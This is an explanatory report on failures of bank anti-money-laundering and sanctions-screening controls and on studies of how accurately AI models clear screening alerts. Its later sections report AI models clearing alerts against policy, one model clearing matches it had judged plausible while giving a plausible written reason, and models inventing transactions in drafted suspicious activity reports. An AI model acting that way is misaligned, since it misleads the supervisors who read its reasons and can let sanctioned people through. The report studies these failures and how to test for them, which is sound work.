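If the two analysts agree on 93% of alerts, kappa is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A bank that reported only the 93% would make its review look far more consistent than it was.

A vendor may advertise that its AI agent agrees with human analysts 93% of the time. In this example, that would make the agent about as consistent with the analysts as they are with one another, which isn't very consistent. Agreement also doesn't make a decision correct, as the NatWest case shows, where investigators agreed with one another 19 times.

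### Why enforcement cases can't give a success rate

Regulators publish orders about banks whose checks failed, so these orders can't show how often human review succeeds. If 1,000 launderers use a country's banks and reviewers report 900 of them, the police might later expose 10 of the 100 they missed. If reviewers report only 500, the police might expose 10 of the other 500. Both cases produce 10 scandals, so someone who read only the records of those scandals couldn't tell which reviewers were better.

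Successes are also harder to see than failures, which can lead to a court judgment. When a teller's suspicion leads to a suspicious activity report (SAR), the law requires the bank to keep the report secret, and the launderer may just move to another bank.

The cases probably also exaggerate how well staff spot suspicious customers. After a scandal, investigators search the bank's emails for anyone who raised a concern, and in a large bank they are likely to find somebody. They don't usually count the times when staff reported innocent customers, such as an honest jeweller or a family selling a house. NatWest's 11 internal reports on Fowler Oldfield are hard to judge without knowing how many reports its staff filed on innocent customers in the same period. If there were thousands, the bank's investigators had some excuse for treating the Fowler Oldfield reports as routine.

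Enforcement cases show that a bank can have a person decide every alert and yet investigate almost nothing, and that several employees can recognise a crime without stopping it. They don't show how common either failure is.

### Finding out how many cases reviewers miss

A bank could test its analysts with invented cases too, by hiding them among the ordinary alerts. If the analysts escalated 240 out of 300, their miss rate on those cases would be 20%, which the bank could compare with an AI agent's. The analysts mustn't know which cases are invented, and they need to work at their normal speed. The bank also has to make sure nobody sends an invented case to the police.

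Independent double review can give an estimate, from real cases, of how many cases reviewers miss. Suppose two analysts separately review the same large set of alerts. One finds 40 cases that turn out to deserve a SAR, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The first analyst caught 24 of the second's 30, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. If that rate holds for all the cases, there were about 40 / 0.8 = 50 in the set. Together the analysts found 46, which leaves about four that neither found.

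This method assumes that the analysts' mistakes are independent, but the NatWest case suggests they may not be. If both analysts trust the same relationship manager, they will miss the same customers, and the estimate will be too optimistic. It would be better to give the second analyst more time and fuller records than the first.

For each person convicted of moving criminal money through a bank, police and prosecutors could check whether the bank's software had raised an alert, its staff had made a report, and anyone had filed a SAR before the police first made contact. Unlike enforcement orders, these cases would include banks that did their job. They would also include too many of the people whom reviewers caught, because a SAR makes a conviction more likely. Police could reduce that bias by starting with launderers they discovered in some other way, such as through an informant or a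 drugs raid.

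## How automated controls failed in enforcement cases

NatWest and TD Bank accepted criminals' cash even though employees had reported it. A fault in monitoring software can be harder to catch, because the software raises no alert about a payment it never examines. Regulators have penalised banks, a broker and two technology companies for such faults, some of which lasted most of a decade.

Most of the systems in the eight cases below followed fixed rules, and none of the cases involved an AI agent. But an agent that clears alerts would still rely on data feeds, thresholds and sanctions lists like the ones that failed in these cases.

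### Records that never reached the system

Danske Bank's Irish branch used monitoring software that head office ran from Denmark. Danske installed it in 2005 with filters that excluded certain kinds of customer, and didn't check whether those filters complied with Ireland's 2010 AML law. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Danske Bank A/S fined €1,820,000 and reprimanded* (2022), the software therefore left some banks, insurers, stockbrokers and other customers unmonitored for almost nine years, including some that Danske had rated as high-risk.

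Between August 2015 and March 2019, about one in 40 transactions at Danske's Irish branch went unmonitored. Danske's internal auditors had found the gap in May 2015, but head office told neither the branch nor the Irish central bank. The branch discovered it in October 2018, and Danske closed it by the following March.

The gap may have done little harm. The branch mostly serves large companies and public bodies, including the central bank that fined it. Danske said an outside review of transactions from 2016 to 2019 had found a very low risk of suspicious activity, but it had no good way to know this before the review.

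Metro Bank in Britain failed to monitor some transactions because of a date mismatch. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the bank's monitoring system, which went live in June 2016, accepted transactions only if it already had a record of the account. If a customer opened an account and used it the same day, the account record carried the next day's date. The program that collected new records looked for the previous day's date, so it missed the account. The monitoring system then rejected every transaction on that account until the account record next changed.

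Metro found the fault in April 2019 while testing an upgrade to its main banking system, and fixed it that July. By then, 46.5 million transactions worth £31.5 billion had gone unmonitored. Including transactions that may have failed to load for other reasons, the total was more than 60 million, worth over £51 billion. The FCA fined Metro £16.7 million.

Someone who opens an account to move stolen money has good reason to use it at once, so the fault may have favoured criminals. When Metro finally ran its monitoring rules over the missing accounts, it got 15,108 alerts and filed 153 more SARs, or about one for every 305,000 unmonitored transactions. It had already filed 1,403 SARs on customers covered by the review, some of whom had other accounts that the system did monitor. A coding error in the review itself left out more than 4,000 alerts until an audit found it.

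Comparing daily transaction counts would have exposed the original fault. If a bank's records show a million transactions for the day and the monitoring system has received 940,000, staff know to look for the other 60,000. Metro introduced this check in December 2020, four and a half years after the monitoring system launched. Hickman & Rose's *Metro Bank*, a law firm's commentary, notes that faulty data feeds recur in the FCA's cases. NatWest's software similarly mistook cash for cheques.

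### Limits on how many alerts people see

U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts its monitoring software produced. It also had too few people to review them, according to the trade site Banking Dive. Bethencourt reports in *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures* that the limits delayed or prevented thousands of suspicious activity reports, and that fines and forfeitures in the case came to more than $613 million in 2018.

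A cap on alerts does the most damage when suspicious activity is highest. If a bank allows 400 alerts a day and 500 customers behave suspiciously, it misses a fifth of them. If 800 do, it misses half, but its analysts still see 400 alerts.

Merrill Lynch, a brokerage owned by Bank of America, used a risk score to decide which alerts to investigate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, penalised the firm in June 2026. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2026), software grouped related alerts and gave each group points for risk. Investigators saw only groups with 20 points or more. A lower-scoring group could gain points if new alerts joined it, but otherwise its alerts expired unread after 13 months.

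The companies regularly tested samples of the groups scoring below 20 points, a form of below-the-line testing. From at least April 2020, the results showed that investigating certain low-scoring groups would often lead to a SAR, in some instances more often than investigating groups already under review. The companies did not change the threshold until December 2023.

The unreported activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars, and Merrill agreed to pay $7.5 million without admitting the findings. The SEC doesn't explain why the companies waited, but a lower threshold would have meant more work for investigators.

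Employees' reports went into the same scoring system as the automated alerts. A branch worker's report could therefore expire unread if its group scored too low, although the SEC doesn't say how often this happened. A bank that keeps staff reports as a safeguard against faulty software should probably not use software to choose which ones get read.

Merrill had earlier used the wrong reporting threshold for more than ten years. Brokers must report suspicious activity of $5,000 or more, but Merrill applied a $25,000 threshold that national banks may use in some cases. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, found that Merrill had failed to file nearly 1,500 suspicious activity reports. FINRA and the SEC (2023) each imposed a $6 million penalty. A person or an AI agent following the company's policy would have left those cases unreported.

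### A penalty for the risk officer

In March 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, a former U.S. Bank executive, $450,000. As chief operational risk officer from June 2012 to June 2014, he was blamed by FinCEN for leaving the limits on alerts in place and allowing AML staffing to remain "woefully inadequate". Subordinates and regulators had warned him that capping alerts was dangerous, according to a statement by FinCEN's director quoted in Banking Dive. A note by the law firm Steptoe, *FinCEN Penalizes Compliance Officer for Anti-Money Laundering Failures*, calls the action unprecedented.

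ACFCS, an association of financial crime specialists, reports that some people doubt such a penalty is legal because, they argue, only AML officers and the board are formally accountable for gaps in a bank's program. That rule would protect any other executive who controls the AML department's budget, even though an AML officer who wants 50 more analysts can't hire them if someone more senior refuses.

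Personal penalties could give executives the same incentive to over-report that Hill and Davidson see in fines on banks. They may also deter some careful people from taking the job.

The threat of a penalty does little if nobody is clearly responsible. Metro couldn't establish who had been responsible before 2020 for making sure its monitoring system received complete data. A bank that uses an AI agent could easily end up in the same position, because a vendor supplies the model, engineers connect it to the bank's records, and compliance staff write the policy.

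The equivalent of U.S. Bank's cap for an AI agent would be a limit on how many alerts it may escalate. If a bank's two analysts can read 96 cases a day between them and the agent escalates 130, a manager might be tempted to adjust the instructions until the agent escalates only 96. A log of changes to the agent's instructions should also include any warnings against those changes.

### Incomplete lists and misspelt names

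From July 2017 to January 2023, Starling, a British bank without branches, checked its individual customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK sanctions list. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Starling traces this to a wrong setting in the screening software, which compared customers only with listed people who were British citizens or lived in the UK.

The software raised no sanctions alerts on individual customers between 1 July 2022 and 30 January 2023. Starling didn't track how many alerts it usually got, so their absence didn't stand out. Its compliance staff found the fault when they reviewed the whole screening process. After correcting the setting, Starling screened its 3.5 million customers again and got about 48,000 alerts. At least one person on the list had opened an account.

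The FCA fined Starling £29 million in September 2024, partly for opening 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing to stop. The engineers who had to change the software to comply didn't know about the agreement.

A bank can set up a warning for when its screening software stops producing alerts. If the software averages one alert per working day, and alerts arrive at random, a full week without any would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The bank could detect a failure sooner by adding a fictitious customer with a listed person's name each morning and checking that an alert appears. It would have to vary the name, because Starling's software could have passed this test every day for five years if the name had always belonged to a listed person who lived in Britain.

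Sanctions law also applies to companies that aren't banks. On 24 February 2015 OFAC added SIS, a Slovenian software company, to its main list of blocked persons. Apple, which sold SIS's apps, screened its developers against the new entries that day and missed the company. Apple had recorded it as "SIS DOO", while OFAC had listed it as "SIS d.o.o.", using the Slovenian abbreviation for a limited company.

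OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019) points out that Apple also had the same address for SIS as the sanctions list did. Apple had the full name of the company's majority owner, who was on the list too. But its records listed the owner as an "account administrator", and Apple screened only people recorded as developers.

SIS later transferred its apps to two other companies, one of which was formed a few days after the listing. No Apple employee reviewed the transfers. Apple identified SIS in February 2017, after improving its screening software, but continued for several months to pay one of the other companies for the apps. Apple settled for $466,912. The newsletter Report on Supply Chain Compliance (2020) compares the case with that of Cobham Holdings, which also screened a listed party, found no match and kept doing business with it.

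Amazon's software failed to flag an address in "Yalta, Krimea", even though Yalta is a city in Crimea, which was under US sanctions. OFAC (2020) found that Amazon had also accepted orders for Iranian embassies. In several hundred instances, the software failed to flag people on sanctions lists even though their names and addresses were spelled correctly. These failures occurred between November 2011 and October 2018. Most of the orders were for cheap consumer goods. Amazon reported itself and paid $134,523, half of what the orders were worth.

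An employee or a modern language model that saw SIS's record beside the list entry would almost certainly have recognised the company. But at most companies neither would see the record, because records reach them only after simpler software has flagged a possible match.

### Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines

In May 2012, as part of a project to renew its cash machines, Commonwealth Bank of Australia began installing machines that counted cash and credited it to an account immediately, work that a teller might otherwise have done. Customers could deposit up to A$20,000 at a time without identifying themselves and then send the money abroad at once, according to Fox Business' *Commonwealth Bank Blames Coding Error for Alleged Breaches of Money-Laundering Law*. In the first month, five machines took in A$868,825. Five years later, 805 machines were taking in about A$1.7 billion a month.

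Commonwealth Bank's policy required it to assess the risk of money laundering before it adopted new technology. In a statement attached to its *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018), the bank admitted that it hadn't done this for the machines. AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, had sued the bank.

Australian banks must report every cash transaction of A$10,000 or more. After Commonwealth Bank introduced a new code for cash deposits in 2012, its reporting software stopped recognising most of the large deposits made through its deposit machines. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018), the judge found that 53,506 reports were late, about 95% of those due for the machines over almost three years. The deposits totalled A$625 million, of which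 about A$17.5 million was linked to money-laundering syndicates or related accounts. The bank learned of the fault only when the regulator, AUSTRAC, asked about anomalies in the bank's reports.

The bank also made a mistake when it merged data from two systems, which left some fields blank in its monitoring software. For three years, alerts on 778,370 accounts didn't always appear as intended. In June 2018 the court approved a penalty of A$700 million for these and other failures.

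A teller might have become suspicious of someone who repeatedly deposited bundles of cash, but some NatWest branches accepted millions over the counter without reporting it. Commonwealth Bank's staff noticed the laundering through its deposit machines. The bank reported suspicions about the machines to AUSTRAC in 2014, and by July 2015 it had evidence that criminal syndicates were using them to launder several million dollars, but it didn't limit daily deposits until November 2017.

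In July 2016 the bank decided that its monitoring had reduced the risk from the machines to a low level. It took the reports staff were filing on suspicious deposits as a sign that the monitoring worked. But those reports covered only the cases it had caught, so they couldn't show how many it had missed.

Analysts also made mistakes. On 40 occasions the bank filed reports late or not at all because it had already reported similar activity on the account in the previous three months, much as Shinhan's analysts did. On another 69, it filed late or not at all after the police had asked for details of the accounts. When the bank decided to close a suspicious account, it sometimes gave the customer 30 days' notice, during which the customer could keep moving money.

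### Could a reviewer have found the fault?

The table considers an analyst who reviews alerts and does nothing else.

| Company | How long the fault lasted | How it came to light | Could the analyst have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danske's Irish branch | Almost 9 years | Internal audit, and later the branch itself | Unlikely, since the software didn't monitor these customers |
| Metro Bank | 3 years | Test of an upgrade | Only by noticing that few new accounts raised alerts |
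| U.S. Bank | At least 2 years | The bank had set the cap itself | Yes, if the analyst knew about the cap |
| Merrill Lynch (points threshold) | More than 3½ years | The companies' own samples | Only by reading cases below the threshold |
| Starling | 5½ years | Compliance review | Yes, from the lack of alerts |
| Apple | 2 years | Better screening software | No, because no alert appeared |
| Amazon | Almost 7 years | The company itself | No, because no alerts appeared |
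| Commonwealth Bank (cash reports) | Almost 3 years | Questions from AUSTRAC | No, because software handled these reports |

Most of the faults affected what reached the analysts, so requiring a person to decide every alert would have done little to expose those faults. The people best placed to find them had other jobs, such as testing upgrades, auditing the system or receiving the filed reports.

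Analysts can still help, because they see many cases and may remember what is usual. An analyst who has handled alerts on Turkish names for years might wonder why none have come up this month. An AI agent that handles each alert separately would miss the change unless the bank also had it compare this month's alerts with earlier ones.

### Somebody often knew

The faults behind Apple's mismatched name and Commonwealth Bank's missing cash reports seem to have lasted because nobody was in a position to notice them, but that explanation doesn't fit several of the other cases.

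Metro's IT staff had expected rejected records to be a problem before the system went live. In January 2018 a committee that oversaw financial crime agreed to review whether the concern was justified, but then deleted this decision from the minutes because the concern "had not yet been substantiated". With no reminder in the minutes, the committee didn't discuss the issue again until April 2019.

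In April 2018, other staff at Metro warned in a report that a record might "fail silently". They found that only 0.48% of customers were missing from the monitoring system, but that the system had rejected 10.8% of transactions the previous month. The second figure included internal transfers that didn't need monitoring, which made it hard to tell how serious the problem was. The FCA accepts that Metro needed to do more analysis. The staff hadn't found the error in the dates, but they had identified the right place to look a year before the upgrade test.

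Danske's auditors knew about the filters more than three years before the Irish branch did. U.S. Bank's staff warned about the cap, and Merrill's samples showed what its threshold missed. In March 2021 the FCA told Starling that it was checking customers only against listed people with links to the UK. Starling said it accepted the risk. Its compliance staff identified the faulty setting almost two years later.

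Faults that nobody notices don't lead to fines, so these cases may overstate how often staff know about a fault. But when staff do notice one, a bank could at least keep the report open until someone with authority fixes the fault or signs a written reason for leaving it. At Metro, leaving the fault unfixed would have required a senior manager to explain why the bank didn't need to look into millions of rejected records.

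### Which lessons apply to an AI agent

An agent would probably handle the spelling problems better than the older software did, because a language model can recognise that "DOO" and "d.o.o." are the same, or that Krimea is Crimea. However, comparing each of the example bank's 10 million names and payments with 3,088 listed people would take about 31 billion comparisons a year. Banks are therefore likely to keep a simple filter in front of the agent, which means the agent would check only the possible matches that the filter finds.

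The agent would be just as exposed to missing data. If an account never reaches the monitoring system, no alert prompts the agent to check it. The bank needs a separate count of what went in and what came out, which ordinary software can produce. It also needs to retest the agent when the systems that supply its data change, even if the agent stays the same. Commonwealth Bank said its reporting fault began with an unrelated update to its deposit machines.

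Merrill's points system may be the closest parallel to an AI agent. If a bank lets its agent clear any alert that it rates as at least 95% likely to be harmless, that figure serves the same purpose as Merrill's 20 points, and the bank has to be willing to change it when it finds true cases in samples of cleared alerts.

An AI agent's mistakes could be harder to spot than a broken filter's. Starling's fault left seven months without alerts, which anyone counting them would have noticed. If an agent wrongly clears every listed person whose name appears in Turkish spelling, the bank still sees the usual number of alerts and closures, and each closure has a plausible written reason. Planted test cases could reveal the error.

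An AI agent's mistakes may also be harder to undo. Once Metro understood its fault, it could identify the affected accounts and run its rules on them, because a fixed rule produces the same result each time it is run on the same data. An agent might produce a different result the second time, particularly if the vendor has updated the model. The bank could work out which old decisions were unreliable only if it had saved the model version, the instructions and the records the agent read for each alert it cleared.

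## How accurately AI clears alerts

A developer can always make an AI agent miss fewer listed people by having it escalate more innocent ones, so a useful accuracy test has to report both kinds of mistake.

Few public tests measure how accurately AI clears alerts, partly because banks can't publish their customers' files. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, avoided this problem in November 2026 by using fictional customers.

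### A test with 12,200 invented customers

The test used 7,103 entries for people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. Of the 12,200 invented customers, 1,200 represented listed people. Their names appeared in six forms, including aliases, Turkish spellings and typing errors. Half had birth dates that matched the list, and the rest had small discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month.

The other 11,000 customers were innocent. Some had a listed person's name but a birth date at least five years away. Others, the "near-name" customers, had a listed person's birth date and a similar-looking surname. The rest were a general population with common names and random birth dates.

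Screening software raised 7,383 alerts on these customers. Fuzzy matching produced 5,823 of them, and the rest came from embeddings, which turn names into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar the names are. Three open-weight language models, which a bank can run on its own computers, then reviewed every alert under the same 291-word policy. Under that policy, they could clear an alert only if the birth date clearly conflicted with the list entry or the name was clearly a different one.

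Huyut compared the models with three simple rules. The first escalated everything. The second escalated only customers whose birth date matched exactly, and it missed about half of the listed people. The third, the policy rule, cleared customers whose birth dates conflicted under the policy. For alerts from fuzzy matching, it escalated everyone else.

On those fuzzy-matching alerts, the policy rule escalated 298 of the 1,653 innocent customers with alerts. DeepSeek's model escalated 206, Alibaba's Qwen 86 and Google's Gemma 7. The models did better because they could judge names. Only the surname showed that a near-name customer was someone else, so the policy rule had to escalate every such customer.

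### How 21 customers reversed the safety result

Huyut registered a safety test before running the models. A model would pass if its miss rate was less than two percentage points above the policy rule's, after allowing for chance. The policy rule missed 1.8% of the listed customers who had an alert. The three models missed between 1.5% and 2.2%, and all of them passed.

The policy rule should have missed nobody, because every listed customer was supposed to have a birth date that the policy treats as compatible. Huyut traced the misses to the program that invented the customers. To create a small discrepancy, it sometimes changed one digit of the day, and if the result was 0 or above 28, it used 18 instead. Someone born on the 30th could therefore end up with a birth date on the 18th, which the policy treats as a conflict.

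The fault affected 21 customers. The policy rule cleared those with alerts, as the policy required, but the test counted them as misses. The models escalated nearly all of them, against the policy, and the test counted this as correct. Without these customers, the policy rule misses nobody and the models still miss 1.6% to 2.2%. Allowing for chance, the models' true miss rates could be 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points above the rule's, so none of the models passes.

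A small number of customers could reverse the result because the comparison depended on about 20 misses per method. In a smaller pilot, the policy rule had already missed 1.8%, but nobody investigated. A bank that tests its own agent could include a rule whose correct score it knows in advance, and treat any other score as a sign that the test is faulty.

The policy rule scored perfectly partly because the test was designed so that no listed customer would have a seriously wrong birth date. Some real listed customers do, and the rule would clear all of them. The models caught such people by accident in this test, but a bank could hardly rely on them to keep departing from its policy in the right cases.

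### Each model had its own weakness

DeepSeek's model missed 21 listed people after the correction, and 20 of those cases involved a small date discrepancy. The model usually treated the discrepancy as a conflict, contrary to the policy. It might well have cleared the Turkish supplier whose day and month were swapped.

Gemma missed 17 people. In 11 of these cases it decided that a reordered or mistyped name belonged to someone else.

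In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen correctly judged that the name and date could belong to the listed person, then cleared the alert anyway. A supervisor who read only the reason Qwen gave would have found nothing wrong. Ordinary software could catch these mistakes by checking whether the decision follows from the model's assessments. That check would not have caught Gemma's mistakes, because Gemma's decisions followed from its wrong assessments.

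All three models classified the birth date correctly in more than 98% of alerts, which is good for a language model but worse than simple code.

### The same rates at the example bank

The example bank gets 100,000 sanctions alerts a year, of which 100 are true matches. The table applies the test's rates to these alerts. It treats each alert as a separate customer and leaves out the 21 faulty customers when counting misses.

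| Method | Innocent customers escalated | Needless escalations a year | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 100% | 99,900 | 0 |
| Policy rule | 18.0% | About 18,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 12.5% | About 12,500 | About 2 |
| Qwen | 5.2% | About 5,200 | About 2 |
| Gemma | 0.4% | About 400 | 1 or 2 |

Gemma would send investigators about 17,600 fewer cases a year than the policy rule. At ten minutes each, that would save more than 2,900 hours, and a level-2 investigation often takes longer. But Gemma would also miss one or two more listed people.

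It is hard to justify saving review time when the extra misses break the law. But the bank could spend some of that time finding listed people whose names never raise an alert. In Huyut's test, fuzzy matching failed to raise an alert on 83 of the 1,200 listed customers, about five times as many as Gemma wrongly cleared. Most of the 83 had Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling. Fuzzy matching found only 69% of the listed customers with such names.

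Adding embeddings raised that figure to 74% but produced more alerts. With the extra alerts included, the models and the policy rule caught about the same number of listed people, though each caught some that the other cleared. Gemma still escalated 0.6 innocent people per 1,000 customers, compared with 24.3 for the rule. This is probably the best evidence in the study for using a model, because a bank can afford to search more widely if reviewing an alert costs almost nothing.

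### Why a real bank might get different rates

The policy rule's 18% depends on how many near-name customers the test contained. If only 2% of the example bank's innocent alerts involved such people, the rule would escalate about 2,000 cases instead of 18,000, and a model would save much less work. If the bank has no birth date for the person at the other end of a payment, neither the rule nor a model could use it to clear the alert, and the saving would depend entirely on how well the model judged names.

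The name variants were also created by a computer program, whereas real customers make odder mistakes and a sanctioned person may choose a spelling because it gets past the filter. About 40% of the customers with alerts in the test were listed people, compared with one in a thousand at the example bank. The test's 1,653 innocent customers can't include every kind of confusion that 99,900 would produce. The high share of listed people can't have made the models more likely to flag a customer, because they judged each alert separately.

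Huyut used models of moderate size with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so a larger model that reasons before answering might miss fewer people.

### Matching two records

Language models have done very well at a related task, judging whether two records describe the same person, company or ship. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, using 755,540 pairs of records from OpenSanctions, which combines hundreds of sources, such as sanctions lists and company registers, into one database and employs analysts to find duplicates.

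On a sample of these pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4o missed 0.9% of the true matches and wrongly matched about 4% of the other pairs. The statistical matcher that OpenSanctions previously used missed 0.6% of the true matches but wrongly matched more than 60% of the other pairs. That matcher gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men on a Pakistani list who shared a name but had different fathers and identity numbers.

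Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.2 Pro missed 1.3% of true matches and Claude Opus 4.5 missed about 8%, although Opus made fewer false matches than GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 Pro and Opus 4.5 are now about a year old.

When the evidence is thin, the right answer in record matching can differ from the right answer in clearing alerts. Someone cleaning up a database can choose the likelier answer, since wrongly merging two people and wrongly keeping one person's records apart both do damage. An analyst who can't tell whether a customer is the listed person has to escalate the alert. For example, if a customer shares a common name with a listed person and the file contains no birth date, they are probably two different people, but the analyst shouldn't clear the alert because nothing rules out a match.

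The proportions also differ, with true matches making up 77% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "match" would have scored 0.87 out of 1 on the study's main measure. About a third of the pairs were matches that software had added after an analyst merged two related records, which raised every method's score.

Smith and colleagues told the models to assume a match unless they found a conflict, an instruction similar to a bank's policy. The models still tended to treat dates one day apart as proof that the people were different, much as DeepSeek's model did in Huyut's test.

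Reading more than names and dates helps AI models tell people apart. *How LLMs are changing screening* (OpenSanctions, 2026) describes two Austrian records of deputy councillors with a similarity score of 0.97. A model correctly kept them separate because one council was in Schlins and the other in Schruns, a different village. But models have also had difficulty recognising that a defence minister could later become prime minister. OpenSanctions therefore has two models judge each pair and sends the pairs they disagree on to a person.

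Language models also seem good at comparing company names. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested them on 2,756 pairs of company names or street addresses. For example, "Havin Bank Ltd" should match "Havin Bank Limited", but "Haven Banking Co." should not. On average, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy-matching method and found 11% more true matches.

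The addresses and companies came from ten Western countries, and GPT-4o generated the difficult variants. Allen and Hatfield left out people's names because sanctions lists contain so many phonetic spellings of them. Huyut's filter performed worst on those names. The language models were also more than 10,000 times slower than fuzzy matching, which matters little for 100,000 alerts but makes them impractical for billions of comparisons.

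### Real customers at TikTok Pay

Results on real customers were much worse. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time*, tested an agent on 11,846 cases from TikTok Pay, a payment service that checks its users against watchlists. Only 156 were true matches.

Working alone, GPT-4o missed 29% of the true matches and wrongly matched 35% of the other cases. It had missed only 0.9% of the matches in the OpenSanctions pairs. The two studies gave it different instructions as well as different records, so the records may not explain the whole gap. Still, a bank that chose GPT-4o because of its OpenSanctions score could have seen far more errors than it expected.

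The agent, called ARIA, improves on this by consulting a human expert. After reaching an answer, it works through a fixed set of questions about its reasoning and rates its confidence as high, moderate or low. If the rating isn't high, it sends the expert a question, unless it has reached its limit on such questions. It saves the expert's reply with the date and marks older advice as outdated if the reply contradicts it.

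When limited to 1,000 questions, ARIA missed 17 of the 156 matches and wrongly matched about 2,300 innocent users. With no limit, it asked 3,121 questions, or about one for every four cases, missed nine matches and made about 1,400 wrong matches. At the example bank, the error rates with no limit would mean about six missed matches and nearly 12,000 needless escalations a year.

Experts helped more when they explained their answers. With 100 questions, ARIA caught 130 matches when experts could give reasons and rules, compared with 124 when they gave only the right answer.

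GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably do better, but nobody outside the company can check because the cases are private. The right answers to real cases, unlike invented ones, also aren't known for certain. If an agent is graded against the staff's decisions, catching someone they wrongly cleared counts as a false alarm.

### Suspicious transactions are harder

AI clears sanctions alerts more accurately than money-laundering alerts because a birth date can often settle whether the supplier is on a sanctions list, while no single fact settles whether the importer is laundering money.

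In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) built a system that first fetches the bank's policy, the customer's details, the transactions and similar past cases. A language model then recommends dismissing the alert, monitoring the customer or escalating, and has to cite a record for each claim. Software checks the citations, amounts and dates, and sends faulty answers back. Finally, the system changes a fact or removes a record to test whether the recommendation and its reasons change as they should.

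The main test data were 20,000 artificial alerts and more than 16 million artificial transactions, generated from a statistical model of a Danish bank's records. The table restates some results per 100 suspicious alerts.

| Method | Suspicious alerts escalated | Innocent alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold rule | 78 | About 355 |
| Machine learning on payment networks | 71 | About 83 |
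| Language model alone | 60 | About 134 |
| Language model with records and checks | 75 | About 67 |

The full system escalated the fewest innocent alerts but missed a quarter of the suspicious ones. The simple rule missed 22%, so a bank that replaced it with the full system would miss a few more suspicious alerts but save a great deal of work. A language model without the records and checks did worse than ordinary machine learning on both measures.

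Fetching records also made the explanations more reliable. When the language model worked alone, 38% of its citations pointed to records it didn't have. That fell to 4% when the system fetched records for it, and testing each recommendation with changed facts and missing records lowered it to 2%. Even with this testing, when Torres and colleagues removed an important record, the system failed to adjust its explanation properly about a quarter of the time, so a well-cited explanation may not give the real reason for a recommendation.

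These results are also limited by the artificial data, which Torres and colleagues warn may not reflect changes in customers' behaviour, errors in bank records or each bank's own rules. The alerts are labelled mainly as suspicious or normal, so the researchers had to decide which ones counted as cases to monitor.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports results from a month of real use of a system that looks for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. Three analysts reviewed its alerts, and the share that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to 89%. That saved the analysts time, but this share doesn't measure how many true cases the system missed.

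### Finding the right records

An AI agent has to find the relevant parts of a customer's file before it can use them, so it may not read the whole file as supporters of automation expect. In *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2025) measured how much of the relevant information an agent retrieved before it answered. Their test used about 10,000 invented customers and 200 questions of the kind a know-your-customer (KYC) analyst might ask.

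The agent retrieved all of the information it needed for questions about customers' profiles and 90% for questions about sanctions, but only 8% for questions about transactions. An agent like this could correctly report who owns the importer but overlook most of the cash deposits.

On questions about patterns over time, the agent retrieved only 40% of the relevant information, but its answers scored 0.84 out of 1 for sticking to what it had retrieved. An analyst who checked each sentence against the cited records could find every one correct and not notice what was missing. Nie and colleagues didn't ask the agent to clear alerts, so their test doesn't measure how many wrong decisions would follow. The test also used a small model, GPT-4o-mini.

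Long documents raise a similar problem. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) describes a system that splits a scanned file into pages, converts them to text and ranks them by relevance. To save computing time, it sends only the top-ranked pages to a model that reads both the words and the layout. If the page naming one of the importer's owners ranks too low, the model never reads it. A person checking the extracted details afterwards would have to open the original document to notice that an owner was missing.

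### Drafting suspicious activity reports

There is less evidence on how well AI drafts suspicious activity reports (SARs). In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) describe a group of AI agents that identify the likely crime, gather evidence, write a draft and check it before an investigator edits it. They report that the drafts were 70% complete on average and saved investigators about 61% of their time.

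The 70% and 61% figures are opinions converted into percentages. Six investigators from one financial technology company rated the drafts from 1 to 5 for completeness and efficiency. Dividing the average ratings, 3.52 and 3.06, by five gives the percentages. By this method, drafts that every investigator rated 1 for efficiency would still count as saving 20% of their time. The ratings suggest that the investigators found the drafts fairly useful, but nobody timed the work or counted the errors.

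Naik and colleagues also tried giving case data directly to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models handled simple cases reasonably well. In complicated cases they invented transactions and conversations, even when told not to add anything, and correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved. An invented transaction in a suspicious activity report (SAR) could lead police to investigate something that never happened.

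### No fair comparison with analysts

None of these studies measured how often human analysts make mistakes on the same alerts. The study by He and colleagues comes closest. It lists human experts as catching every match with no false alarms and taking 12 minutes per case, while ARIA took less than half a minute. But TikTok Pay had previously relied entirely on human review, so the experts apparently scored 100% because their own decisions were used as the right answers.

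In Huyut's test, Gemma's 1.6% miss rate was worse than the policy rule's zero, but that comparison also doesn't show whether Gemma's rate is better or worse than that of an analyst with five minutes per case and a long queue.

A bank could measure its own analysts' accuracy fairly cheaply by hiding some of Huyut's invented customers among their alerts. Huyut published these customers along with the policy and every model's answers. Analysts who missed about five of 300 listed customers would be roughly as accurate as Gemma. If they missed 30, the bank would catch more listed people by using a model that failed the safety test.

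## Whether people can supervise an AI that clears alerts

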